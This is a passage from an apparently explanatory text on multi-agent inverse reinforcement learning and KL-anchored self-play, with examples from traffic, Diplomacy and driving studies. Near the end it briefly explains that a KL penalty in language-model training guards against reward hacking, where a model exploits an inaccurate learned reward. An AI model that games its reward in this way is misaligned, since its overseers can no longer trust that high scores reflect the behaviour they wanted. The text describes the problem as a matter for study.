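But the calculation also shows that a program can mistake a convention for a preference. Suppose A always goes first in one town. Under this kind of equilibrium, the true payoffs would have A going first only half as often as in the recording. A program that assumes the equilibrium can fit the recording better by changing the utilities, for example by giving B a liking for waiting. If the designer later gave that utility to a car in a town where the other driver expects it to go first, both would wait.

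### MA-AIRL

The algorithm that Yu and colleagues built on this idea is called MA-AIRL, for multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Like the multi-agent version of GAIL, it gives each agent its own classifier:

1. Run the current policies in a simulator and record what they do.
2. Train each agent's classifier on a mixture of these recordings and the expert's.
3. Extract a reward function for each agent from its classifier.
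4. Update each agent's policy to earn more of that reward.
5. Repeat until the policies stop improving, and keep both the policies and the reward functions.

GAIL cannot produce a useful reward function at the end of this process. Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the classifier can only answer one half for everything. MA-AIRL avoids this by giving the classifier a particular form,

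$$D_i(s, a) = \frac{e^{f_i(s,a)}}{e^{f_i(s,a)} + q_i(a_i \mid s)}$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that agent $i$'s current policy gives to its action and $f_i$ is the part that the program learns. The classifier still ends up at one half, but this now requires $e^{f_i}$ to equal $q_i$. If the learned B waits 99% of the time when A goes, $f$ must be $\ln 0.99$ for waiting and $\ln 0.01$ for going. The difference is $\ln 99$, the same 4.6 as before, so the information about payoffs is still there when the classifier can no longer tell the two apart.

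However, $f$ is not yet a reward that a designer could use elsewhere. At the end of training it approximates the advantage, or how far an action beats what the expert would normally get. If turning left at the church is the way home, turning left has a high advantage there. A program that treated this as a reward would go on turning left after the council had closed the road. Yu and colleagues therefore split the function into two parts:

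$$f_i(s, a, s') = g_i(s, a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $h$ is meant to capture how good each state is, and $g$ is the reward estimate that the program keeps. Terms like those in $h$ are a form of reward shaping that doesn't change the best policies or, in games, the set of Nash equilibria. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether they are part of the true reward. The split puts them in $h$ so that they distort $g$ less.

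Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on three small simulated games. Song and colleagues had already used two of them, keep-away and communication (the game with a speaker and a listener). In the third, navigation, three agents have to cover three landmarks. The experts were programs trained on the true rewards, and the learners had 200 recorded episodes of 50 steps each. The learned policies imitated the experts well. In navigation, random behaviour scored −391, the experts −43, MA-AIRL −48 and the multi-agent version of GAIL −53.

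Yu and colleagues checked the inferred rewards against the true ones. A linear correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and a rank correlation of 1 would mean that outcomes have the same order under both.

| Game | Rank, GAIL | Rank, MA-AIRL | Linear, GAIL | Linear, MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.792 | 0.934 | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Communication | 0.879 | 0.936 | 0.612 | 0.848 |
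| Keep-away, agent | 0.424 | 0.534 | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| Keep-away, adversary | 0.653 | 0.907 | 0.392 | 0.667 |

MA-AIRL's rewards are closer to the true rewards in every row. They are close in the cooperative games but less so where interests conflict. A linear correlation of 0.667 means that the inferred reward accounts for only about 44% of the variation in the true one. Yu and colleagues also didn't train agents on the inferred rewards in a different game, so their results don't directly test whether rewards transfer better than behaviour.

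MA-AIRL also has practical limits. Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic*, point out that it needs a lot of data and had been tested only with a few agents. Sengadu Suresh, Gui and Doshi (2023), in *Dec-AIRL*, object that it requires every agent to know the full state of the world. They wanted a robot to watch two people sort onions on a conveyor belt, then do the same job alongside a person. The robot cannot know whether its partner has already judged an onion to be blemished, and if it guesses wrong, both may reach for the same one. Their version infers one reward function for the team, but each agent acts only on what it can observe. They report that, in an experiment with human demonstrators, it avoided such clashes much better than MA-AIRL.

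### A more recent method

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAMQL, a method that infers rewards without training a classifier against a policy. MAMQL learns the long-run value of each action for each agent, averaged over the other agents' likely actions. Each agent chooses higher-valued actions exponentially more often, and training adjusts the values until the agents behave like the experts. The reward for an action is then its value minus the value of what comes afterwards.

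They tested it in three simulated settings. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each and purple gems for 6 points each. They can collect a purple gem only if both stand on it at the same time. In Overcooked, two cooks make and deliver onion soup. In the third setting, four cars have to get through an intersection, with 2 points for arriving and −4 for a collision. The table shows average rewards. IQ-Learn is an earlier single-agent method that Haynam and colleagues also extended to several agents.

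| Method | Gems | Overcooked | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert programs | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| Behaviour cloning | about 4.5 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| IQ-Learn, each agent separately | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| IQ-Learn, extended | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| MA-AIRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |

MAMQL matched the experts at the intersection and came close in Gems, but reached only about half their score in Overcooked. The squared errors in its inferred rewards were 3 to 300 times smaller than those of the other methods. MA-AIRL did worse than plain cloning in Gems and at the intersection, which is surprising after its success in the earlier games. Haynam and colleagues ran it themselves and say that they tuned all the methods thoroughly, so the most likely explanation is that adversarial training works well on some tasks and badly on others. A designer has reason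 to be cautious about any single set of results, including MAMQL's.

### What an equilibrium leaves undetermined

Better algorithms cannot recover information that the behaviour doesn't contain. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) studies the feasible reward set, which is the set of all reward functions consistent with the observed behaviour.

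Their running example is a game in which two players each choose Stag or Hare. Each gets 3 if both choose Stag, 1 if both choose Hare, and 0 otherwise. If an observer sees both choose Stag, this gives only one inequality for each player, as in the narrow gap example. Freihaut and Ramponi show two of the reward tables that fit. In one, Stag is always the better choice, so both choosing Hare is no longer an equilibrium. In the other, there are new equilibria in which one player chooses Stag and the other Hare. An agent that relied on either table could misjudge how the other player would respond to a change.

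Single-agent problems also have many feasible rewards, including useless ones such as a constant. But all the optimal policies for a given reward have the same value, so it doesn't matter which one the expert was following. In a game, however, different equilibria can have very different values. Freihaut and Ramponi consider accepting only rewards that are consistent with every equilibrium of the original game. This would narrow the set of feasible rewards, but computing even one Nash equilibrium is intractable in general, and a recording of one town's traffic shows only one equilibrium.

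They then assume that the players choose noisily. If one player chooses Stag 78% of the time and the other 89%, and the observer knows how noisy each player is and that their payoffs are symmetric, the observer has two equations. These correctly imply that a player loses about 3 by switching to Hare when the other chooses Stag, and about 1 by switching to Stag when the other chooses Hare. (Freihaut and Ramponi print the first difference with the wrong sign.) The example works because the players have the same payoffs but different noise levels. If both were equally noisy, the observer would have the same equation twice.

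Noisy behaviour generally reveals only each action's reward averaged over what the other players do. In the narrow-gap example, if the drivers can't see each other's choices, there is an equilibrium at temperature 1 in which each goes on about 27% of mornings. A gains 3 points by going if B waits, and loses 12 if B goes. But a gain of 10 and a loss of 31 would have the same average, so A would behave identically. MAMQL has the same limitation because it recovers average rewards and then fits a full reward function that agrees with them.

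Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on noise to make the equilibrium unique. At the narrow gap, this takes a lot of noise. At temperature 1 there are still several equilibria, including one in which A goes on 95% of mornings and B almost never does. At temperature 4 there is only one, but each driver goes on about 36% of mornings and they crash on 13%, which is not expert behaviour.

Under stronger assumptions, behaviour can determine the reward up to a constant. This holds if the game is zero-sum and each reward is the sum of one part that depends on the first player's action and another that depends on the second's. These assumptions exclude games where coordination matters. When two cars meet at the gap, the effect of one going depends on whether the other goes too, so no such sum could describe the reward.

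Freihaut and Ramponi also give the first bounds on how much data is enough to recover the feasible set. The bounds grow with the number of joint actions, which is 1,024 for ten agents with two actions each and over a million for twenty. The bound for noisy experts also grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action, so a probability of 1% adds a factor of 100 million. These are upper bounds, so a good algorithm may need much less data.

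### Experts who are not rational

All of these methods assume that experts choose better actions more often than worse ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without that assumption. In their model, the observer sees only the agent's behaviour, which results from both a utility function and a planner, meaning whatever process the agent uses to turn its utilities into actions.

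B could be waiting at the gap because B is a sensible driver who dislikes crashing, a driver who loves crashing but always picks the worst action available, or one who wants nothing and waits out of habit. An observer who is free to choose the planner can make each explanation fit everything B does in every situation, so more recordings would not help. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, since absurd explanations can be about as simple as the reasonable one, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. The observer has to add an assumption about what people want or how they go wrong, and behaviour alone cannot provide it.

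One reply is that designers have many such assumptions. They know that drivers don't want to crash, and they can ask drivers about the less obvious cases. Another is that the problem does not affect prediction, because the sensible driver and the one who gets everything backwards behave identically, and a designer could predict B's next move correctly from either explanation. But designers who use inverse reinforcement learning usually give the inferred utility to a competent planner, and if the utility has the wrong sign, the car will try to crash.

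A less extreme worry is that the designer's model of the expert is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that even mild errors can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, the designer can easily get the discount factor wrong. Suppose a driver takes 2 points now instead of 3 points five steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 3 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.8 points to him now, so he has chosen correctly. A designer who assumes a factor of 0.99 would infer that the later reward is at most 2.1 points instead of 3, and would carry that mistake into every plan made with the inferred utility.

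Haynam and colleagues accept that people may have biases that the noisy-choice model cannot capture, and their own experts were all programs. They suggest modelling the biases directly, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) did for single agents in *Human Irrationality*. Chan and colleagues found that treating a systematic bias as random noise can be worse than making no inference, but that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one if the designer models the irrationality correctly. At the gap, a B who never made mistakes would show only that he prefers waiting to crashing, whereas a B who pulls out one time in a hundred also gives some idea of how strongly he prefers it.

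## The case for combining a simple reward with a few demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover a whole utility function, including parts that a designer could have written down. For example, a designer already knows that drivers want to arrive and don't want to crash. Driving recordings are more useful for showing which of the many safe ways of arriving people use.

Some researchers therefore write a reward only for what is easy to score, and use demonstrations to select among the many policies that score well.

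This division also suits how quickly each kind of data can be collected. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that simulators can produce between 300,000 and 20 million steps of experience per second on a single consumer graphics card, while recordings of people remain slow to collect.

### The objective

Training has two stages. The designer first clones a policy from the demonstrations and freezes it. This is the anchor policy, $\tau$. The designer then trains a new policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the anchor. Cornelisse and colleagues minimise

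$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

where:

- $\theta$ stands for the adjustable parameters of the new policy.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}}$ is the ordinary loss of a reinforcement learning algorithm, as in plain self-play.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are in a given state.
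- $\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \rho_{\pi_\theta}}$ averages this divergence over the states that the new policy visits, which may not appear in the recordings.
- $\lambda$ is a weight that the designer chooses.

The KL divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tau\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_a \tau(a)\,\log\frac{\tau(a)}{\pi(a)}$$

Suppose the anchor waits at the gap 90% of the time. The divergence is zero if the new policy also waits 90% of the time, about 0.37 if it waits half the time, and about 3.8 if it waits 1% of the time.

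When $\lambda = 0$, the penalty disappears and training is plain self-play. As $\lambda$ grows, the reward matters less and the policy approaches a copy of the anchor, taking on the weaknesses of a cloned policy, including small errors that compound.

### What the weight does at the narrow gap

The research on Diplomacy that introduced this kind of anchor measures the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. For a single decision, the best policy then has a simple form:

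$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$, given what the other agents do. The anchor gives each action a starting probability, which the reward scales up or down.

Suppose that A always goes first in the recordings, but there are so few of them that the clones are imperfect. A's clone goes 90% of the time and B's goes 10% of the time. With the payoffs from the earlier table, the formula gives these equilibria:

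| Weight $\lambda$ | A goes | B goes | They crash | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones alone | 90% | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 20 | 91% | 6% | 5.6% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2.4% |
| 0.1 | Almost always or almost never | The opposite of A | Almost never | Almost never |

With a weight of 2, the drivers follow the recorded custom and make almost none of the clones' mistakes. With a weight of 0.1, they also avoid crashes, but the custom in which B goes first is an equilibrium again, and training could settle on it. The weight must therefore be large enough to rule out the wrong custom but small enough for the reward to correct the anchor's errors.

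The anchor also has to favour one custom. If the designer pooled recordings from two towns with opposite customs, the clones might go half the time. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that giving every action the same probability in the anchor leads to the quantal response equilibrium, the model of noisy players from inverse reinforcement learning. Such an anchor adds noise but does not favour either driver.

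The reward also can't correct a mistake that it doesn't score. If the clone follows other cars too closely and the reward covers only crashes, the penalty for departing from the clone will pull the new policy towards the same habit, at least until it causes collisions.

### Why self-play failed in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but only if the two orders match exactly. Two players who would both gain from an attack therefore have to settle which of them attacks and which supports, and in the "no-press" version they can't discuss it.

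The reward comes from the game's rules. If nobody wins, each player's score is the square of the number of centres they hold, divided by the sum of all players' squares. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play without human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, the researchers tested one copy of a program against six copies of another:

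| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single copy |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, a program that uses human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the second run | DORA | 3.2% |

The two-player game is zero-sum, like chess, so players don't need shared conventions. The seven-player game also has a fixed total score, but players need temporary allies. Even programs from two runs of the same algorithm did badly when they played together, because they had learned different conventions.

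Starting self-play from a clone of human players helps, but it does not keep the policy close to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that programs trained this way became less like people as training went on. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes training on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, with a fixed anchor to prevent this drift.

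### Anchors and the Diplomacy tournament

Jacob and colleagues first used the penalty when a program was choosing its moves, not when it was learning. Their program looks one turn ahead and searches for an equilibrium in which each player values both a high score and staying close to the human clone. With a penalty weight of 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as well as the clone did and scored 1.4 times as much against six clones. With a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5% more than a similar search without an anchor and predicted human orders better.

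In chess and Go as well, the stronger model also played more like a human. Adding search to a model trained to imitate human moves made it win most games against the same model without search, and made it slightly better at predicting human moves. For strong chess players, prediction accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. A likely reason is that strong players look ahead, which a model trained only to imitate does poorly. If so, a model that uses both reward and demonstrations can predict people better than one that uses demonstrations alone.

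Jacob and colleagues also proved that, in the long run, the policy's divergence from the anchor is at most $D/\lambda$, where $D$ is an upper bound on the player's reward. Doubling the weight $\lambda$ therefore halves this limit.

Diplodocus, the program that Bakhtin and colleagues built in 2022, also uses the penalty during self-play, and varies its weight from player to player. During training, some simulated players stay close to the human clone and others put more emphasis on the score. When Diplodocus plays, it models its opponents as a mixture of these types but chooses its own moves with a very small penalty weight, usually 0.0001. It therefore learns to play well among human-like players without having to copy them closely.

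The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The researchers also entered DORA and BRBot, a program trained to get the highest score against six human clones.

| Player | Average score | Games | Rank among 43 regular players |
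|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 50 | 1 |
| Highest-ranked person | 25% ± 6% | 13 | 2 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 50 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 50 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 50 | 32 |

The ranking covers players with at least five games and adjusts for the strength of their opponents and the country they played. "High" and "Low" refer to the weights used in training.

The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is large compared with the margins of error. This is the best evidence on this topic that anchoring helps with real people, who could respond to the program's moves and choose whether to cooperate with it. Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

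Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show that Diplodocus is better than the best people. The results also do not show that it does better than BRBot when playing with people, although it clearly beat BRBot in games among programs, averaging 28–29% against BRBot's 18%. In addition, an organisational mistake ended many of the first 80 or so tournament games too early.

Diplomacy is also a poor test of whether a *few* demonstrations are enough, because Paquette, Lu and colleagues had already assembled a dataset of more than 150,000 human games in *No Press Diplomacy* (2019).

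### Thirty minutes of human driving

In a June 2026 study, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data an anchor needs in driving. The simulated car's only rewards are +1 for getting within two metres of its destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. GIGAFLOW's reward, by comparison, has nine terms.

This reward is extremely lenient by Knox and colleagues' crash test. If we ignore discounting, driving scores higher than staying parked unless more than half of all trips end in a crash. The trained cars crashed far less often than that, as did GIGAFLOW's.

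The researchers trained four anchors on 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. They used only data from the car that carried the sensors, which an expert human drove. Each self-play policy then practised for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, which took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The penalty had a weight of 0.075.

The main test used 10,000 recorded scenes that the policies had not been trained on. The policy drove one car while all other road users repeated their recorded movements. A collision counted as the policy's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the policy's car was moving towards it. The baselines were plain self-play and SMART, an imitation model that generates traffic.

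| Method | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Arrived without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
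| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds. The resulting policy also had fewer of them than SMART, which learned from about 2,500 times as much driving. When SMART had only 30 minutes of data, its at-fault rate was 12.5%. (SMART's low figure in the last column comes mostly from failing to reach the exact destination.)

On its own, the 30-minute clone arrived without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes, compared with 97% for the policy anchored to it. So the reward corrected most of the clone's mistakes, as in the narrow-gap example.

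The anchor also changed how the cars drove. Cars trained with plain self-play finished a scene in 3.8 seconds on average, while the anchored cars took 6.4. The training discounts rewards by 1% every tenth of a second, so arriving 2.6 seconds later reduces the reward by about 23%, which creates an unintended incentive to rush. In the researchers' review of the videos, the anchored cars kept larger gaps, cut in less and yielded more at intersections.

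When the anchored cars did cause a collision, it was usually less severe. The change in a car's speed on impact exceeded 15 miles per hour in 2.0% of their at-fault collisions, compared with 23.3% for plain self-play. (The average of 2.10 m/s that Cornelisse and colleagues print for plain self-play seems too low, because the shares they report imply at least 2.5 m/s.)

### What the anchor costs

The anchored policies left the road about twice as often as the plain self-play policy. With the 30-minute anchor, this offset the reduction in collisions, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed (96.8% against 96.7%). The case for a 30-minute anchor therefore depends on whether hitting another road user matters more than leaving the road. It usually does, but the reward penalized both equally.

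Some of the extra off-road driving may be accurate imitation. When Cornelisse and colleagues converted human recordings into the simulator's discrete movements and replayed them, the human drivers also left the road in 1.2% of scenes, close to the anchored policies' 1.1–1.4%. The researchers do not test this explanation.

Ten minutes of data was too little. The anchor based on it reduced at-fault collisions but raised the overall collision rate from 2.7% to 3.9%, and fewer cars arrived safely than with no anchor.

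The 30-minute figure also leaves out other recorded information. The simulator took its road layouts, starting positions and destinations from as many as 50,000 recorded scenes, totalling 125 hours. With the same 30-minute anchor but only ten practice scenes, the at-fault rate was 14%. Cornelisse and colleagues plausibly argue that this information is much cheaper to collect than good human driving, but the method still needs a lot of it.

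On the 200 test scenes with the most crossing paths, the at-fault rates were 4.9% for plain self-play, 2.1–3.0% for the anchored policies and 2.7% for SMART. The anchored policies still clearly beat plain self-play but had almost no lead over SMART, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that their policies keep the same lead in these scenes.

### Why replayed traffic is not a test with people

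A replayed driver cannot react to the policy's car. If that car merges in front, the replayed driver will not slow down, even where a person would have, and if it hesitates, the replayed driver will not wave it through or lose patience. The test shows whether a policy fits around what people did on one occasion, but not how they would have responded to the policy.

A policy can even learn to exploit the fact that replayed drivers don't react. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies directly against replayed traffic. These policies had an at-fault rate of only 0.2–0.3% in the replay test, better than any anchored self-play policy, but the rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies of them drove with each other. A low collision rate with replayed drivers therefore doesn't guarantee good coordination with drivers who react.

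Cornelisse and colleagues also tested the policies among cars that follow a simple rule for keeping their distance. On the 200 difficult scenes, plain self-play caused collisions in 3.8% of drives and the anchored policies in 2.2–3.6%. The 3-hour anchor, which did best in the main test, was barely better than no anchor here. These cars react, but not as people do, and the researchers leave open how well any of the results would carry over to real roads.

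### How good the anchor has to be

*SPACeR*, a study from October 2025, uses a much stronger anchor, a large traffic model trained on Waymo's recordings. The anchor sees the whole scene and its history, while each self-play driver sees only what is nearby. *SPACeR* also has a different purpose, which is to fill simulators with realistic traffic for testing other driving programs, so realism matters more than reaching a particular destination.

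Its policies trained for 1 billion steps, one twentieth as many as in the later study. On a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with human recordings, they scored 0.741 out of 1, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best imitation model. They were about one-fiftieth the size of the imitation model and simulated traffic nearly ten times as fast.

A simpler clone was much less useful as an anchor in these experiments, raising realism only from 0.710 to 0.716. Cornelisse and colleagues later got a larger improvement, from 0.680 to 0.725, with a simple clone and 30 minutes of data. The two studies differ in training time, penalty and range of movements, so we can't tell which difference mattered. More data did not raise realism further in the later study, and Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the clone's quality limited it.

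A traffic model can be a good anchor even if it is not very realistic. *SPACeR* used a small model with a realism score of 0.636, and the policy anchored to it scored 0.732. The anchor guides each choice, but training can still correct the consequences of those choices.

*SPACeR* also tested which parts of the reward were necessary. With the KL penalty in place, penalties for collisions and leaving the road were enough, and removing the reward for reaching a destination slightly improved realism. Adding a reward for actions that were likely under the traffic model made almost no difference. People drive in many ways, and a policy that always chooses the most likely action loses the variety that the KL penalty helps preserve.

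The realism score also has faults. In one example, a recorded driver turned into a car park and the simulated car continued safely along the road. The simulated car got a lower score, although both choices were reasonable. In Cornelisse and colleagues' study, SMART had the highest realism score despite causing more collisions than the anchored policies.

### The same penalty in language models

Developers also use this penalty to train language models. For InstructGPT (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI first trained a model to imitate answers written by people, then trained a reward model on people's rankings of different answers. Finally, they trained the language model to earn a high learned reward, with the penalty keeping it close to the imitation-trained version. Here the penalty mainly guards against reward hacking, because a learned reward can be badly inaccurate for answers unlike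 those that people ranked. Some later methods omit the penalty. DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to solve maths problems, does so to let the model move far from its starting point as it learns to reason at length. Its reward comes from checking the final answer, which is harder to exploit than a learned estimate of what people would prefer.

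## Why matching the expert can fail when other agents respond

An exact copy is certain to do as well as the expert only if every agent keeps following its learned policy. Whether copying is good enough therefore depends largely on what happens when an agent stops following its policy.

Tang and colleagues study this question with their routing app, in which a planning program learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. Some drivers follow every recommendation. Others are strategic and ignore a recommendation if they expect to do better on another road. For example, a driver in a hurry might ignore the app when it picks a long route.

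### Value gap, regret gap and Nash gap

Write $V_i(\sigma)$ for driver $i$'s value when everyone follows the planner $\sigma$, and $\sigma_E$ for the expert planner. The value gap is the most that any driver loses from the change of planner if everyone obeys:

$$\text{value gap} = \max_i \big[V_i(\sigma_E) - V_i(\sigma)\big]$$

A deviation $\phi_i$ is a rule for disobeying. Given the state and the recommendation, it names the action that driver $i$ takes. Let $V_i(\sigma, \phi_i)$ be driver $i$'s value when $i$ follows this rule and everyone else obeys. A planner's regret is the most that any one driver could gain by disobeying, and the regret gap compares the learner's regret with the expert's:

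$$R(\sigma) = \max_i \max_{\phi_i} \big[V_i(\sigma, \phi_i) - V_i(\sigma)\big], \qquad \text{regret gap} = R(\sigma) - R(\sigma_E)$$

Regret is never negative, because "always obey" counts as one of the rules.

The Nash gap applies the same idea to agents who act independently, without a planner. Bergerault and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{NashGap}(\pi) = \max_i \Big[\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i', \pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi}\Big]$$

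If the experts are at a Nash equilibrium, their regret is zero, so the regret gap equals the Nash gap for independent policies.

Suppose the old app and the new app both give a driver a 30-minute trip. Under the old app, cutting through the town centre would take him 35 minutes, because the app would keep sending other cars there. Under the new app, the same short cut would take him only 26 minutes, because the app would send the other cars elsewhere once his car appeared in the centre. If nobody else is affected and he has no better option, the value gap is zero, but the regret gap is 4 minutes, because the old app's regret is zero and the new app's is 4 minutes.

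### Where the gain from disobeying comes from

Tang and colleagues split an agent's gain from a deviation into three parts:

$$V_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - V_i(\sigma) = \underbrace{V_i(\sigma,\phi_i) - V_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i)}_{\text{I}} + \underbrace{V_i(\sigma_E,\phi_i) - V_i(\sigma_E)}_{\text{II}} + \underbrace{V_i(\sigma_E) - V_i(\sigma)}_{\text{III}}$$

Counting each minute of travel as −1, the short cut through the centre gives:

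- **Term I**, the same short cut under the new app and the old one: −26 − (−35) = 9
- **Term II**, what the short cut would have gained him under the old app: −35 − (−30) = −5
- **Term III**, the difference between the two apps if he obeys: −30 − (−30) = 0

The terms add up to the 4 minutes the driver saves. Matching the expert's behaviour makes Term III zero, and Term II depends only on the expert, so no learner can change it. The demonstrations don't determine Term I. To keep it small, the new app would have to send the other cars where the old app would have sent them after this driver turned off. If nobody turned off in the recordings, we can't learn from them where the old app would have sent those cars.

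With a single agent this difficulty disappears. Let $V^*$ be the best value that any policy can achieve. The agent's regret is then $V^*$ minus the value of its current policy, so the regret gap is

$$\big[V^* - V(\pi)\big] - \big[V^* - V(\pi_E)\big] = V(\pi_E) - V(\pi)$$

which is the value gap. $V^*$ cancels because it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. With several agents, the best that a deviating agent can do depends on how the others have learned to respond, so nothing cancels.

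For matching the expert to fail in this way, the state must also be able to change. In the games with a single payoff table that Waugh and colleagues studied, a deviation cannot lead to a new state, and an exact copy of the players' joint behaviour has the same regret as the original.

### A ten-step counterexample

Tang and colleagues prove that the regret gap can be almost as large as the length of the task, even if learner and expert behave identically in every state the expert visits. Their game has two agents who share a reward and choose among three actions. With a horizon of 10 steps, it works as follows:

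1. Play starts in state $s_0$, where the expert recommends action 1 to both agents. This leads to a lower path on which every reward is zero.
2. If agent 1 takes action 2 in $s_0$ while agent 2 obeys, play goes to a different state, $s_1$.
3. In $s_1$ the expert would recommend action 3 to both agents. Agent 1 then has no way of reaching any reward alone, so disobeying the expert gains nothing.
4. The learner makes the same recommendations as the expert in $s_0$ and along the lower path. In $s_1$, for which it has no data, it recommends action 1 to both agents.
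5. Agent 1 can now take action 2 in $s_0$ and again in $s_1$. This leads to an upper path that pays 1 point in each of the eight remaining steps.

Agents who obey get 0 from either planner, so the value gap is zero. It would be zero under any other reward function too, because the occupancy measures are identical. But the expert's regret is 0 and the learner's is 8, so the regret gap is 8, all of it from Term I. For a horizon of $H$ steps the gap is $H - 2$, so a 100-step task has a gap of 98.

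More recordings of the same kind would not help, because even a million recordings of this game would include no visits to $s_1$. Practice in a simulator, which generative adversarial imitation learning uses to recover from its own mistakes, doesn't solve the problem either. The learner could discover that $s_1$ exists, but not what the expert would have recommended there.

The learner in the proof chooses especially badly in $s_1$, and the theorem does not imply that learners usually do. But guessing uniformly is not safe either. The simplest form of cloning, which Freihaut and colleagues analyse, gives every action the same probability in a state with no data. Agent 2 would then take action 1 a third of the time, and agent 1 could gain at least 8/3 points (about 2.7) by taking action 2 both times.

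### Who loses when an agent deviates

In this example, the two agents share a reward, so agent 1's disobedience also earns agent 2 eight points, and the app's designer would presumably be pleased. A large regret gap means that some agent has a reason to disobey, but it doesn't mean that disobeying will leave anyone else worse off.

Freihaut and colleagues construct a zero-sum game, in which the other player does suffer. The learner has unlimited data, perfectly matches the states the experts visit, and knows exactly how actions change the state. The Nash gap, which for zero-sum games they define as the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone, can still be at least $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is 10 points, when no single step is worth more than 1.

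This result is stronger than Tang and colleagues' counterexample. Freihaut and colleagues point out that a learner who knew the transitions in that earlier game could steer play back towards states the expert had visited. In their own game, every combination of actions in the critical state leads to a different state, and a learner who knows the transitions still can't tell which actions to choose.

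Another player can sometimes gain from a deviation against the learner that would fail against the expert. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues, 2025) uses a game with just three states, one of which the experts never enter. A player who entered that state would lose against the real expert but could gain against a learner with no data on it. No method that relies only on recordings of the experts can rule this out.

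A queue for a motorway exit could work in the same way. Drivers wait their turn partly because others would close up to block anyone who tried to cut in near the front. If that threat always works, nobody tries, and the recordings contain only orderly queues. A car trained on them has no example of a driver closing up to block someone, so it may let in everyone who tries. Its behaviour matches the recordings perfectly until other drivers notice that it lets people in and start cutting in front of it.

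### When a zero regret gap implies a zero value gap

Although a zero value gap doesn't guarantee a zero regret gap, Tang and colleagues show that the value gap must be zero if the regret gap is zero under every possible reward function and agents may use any deviation.

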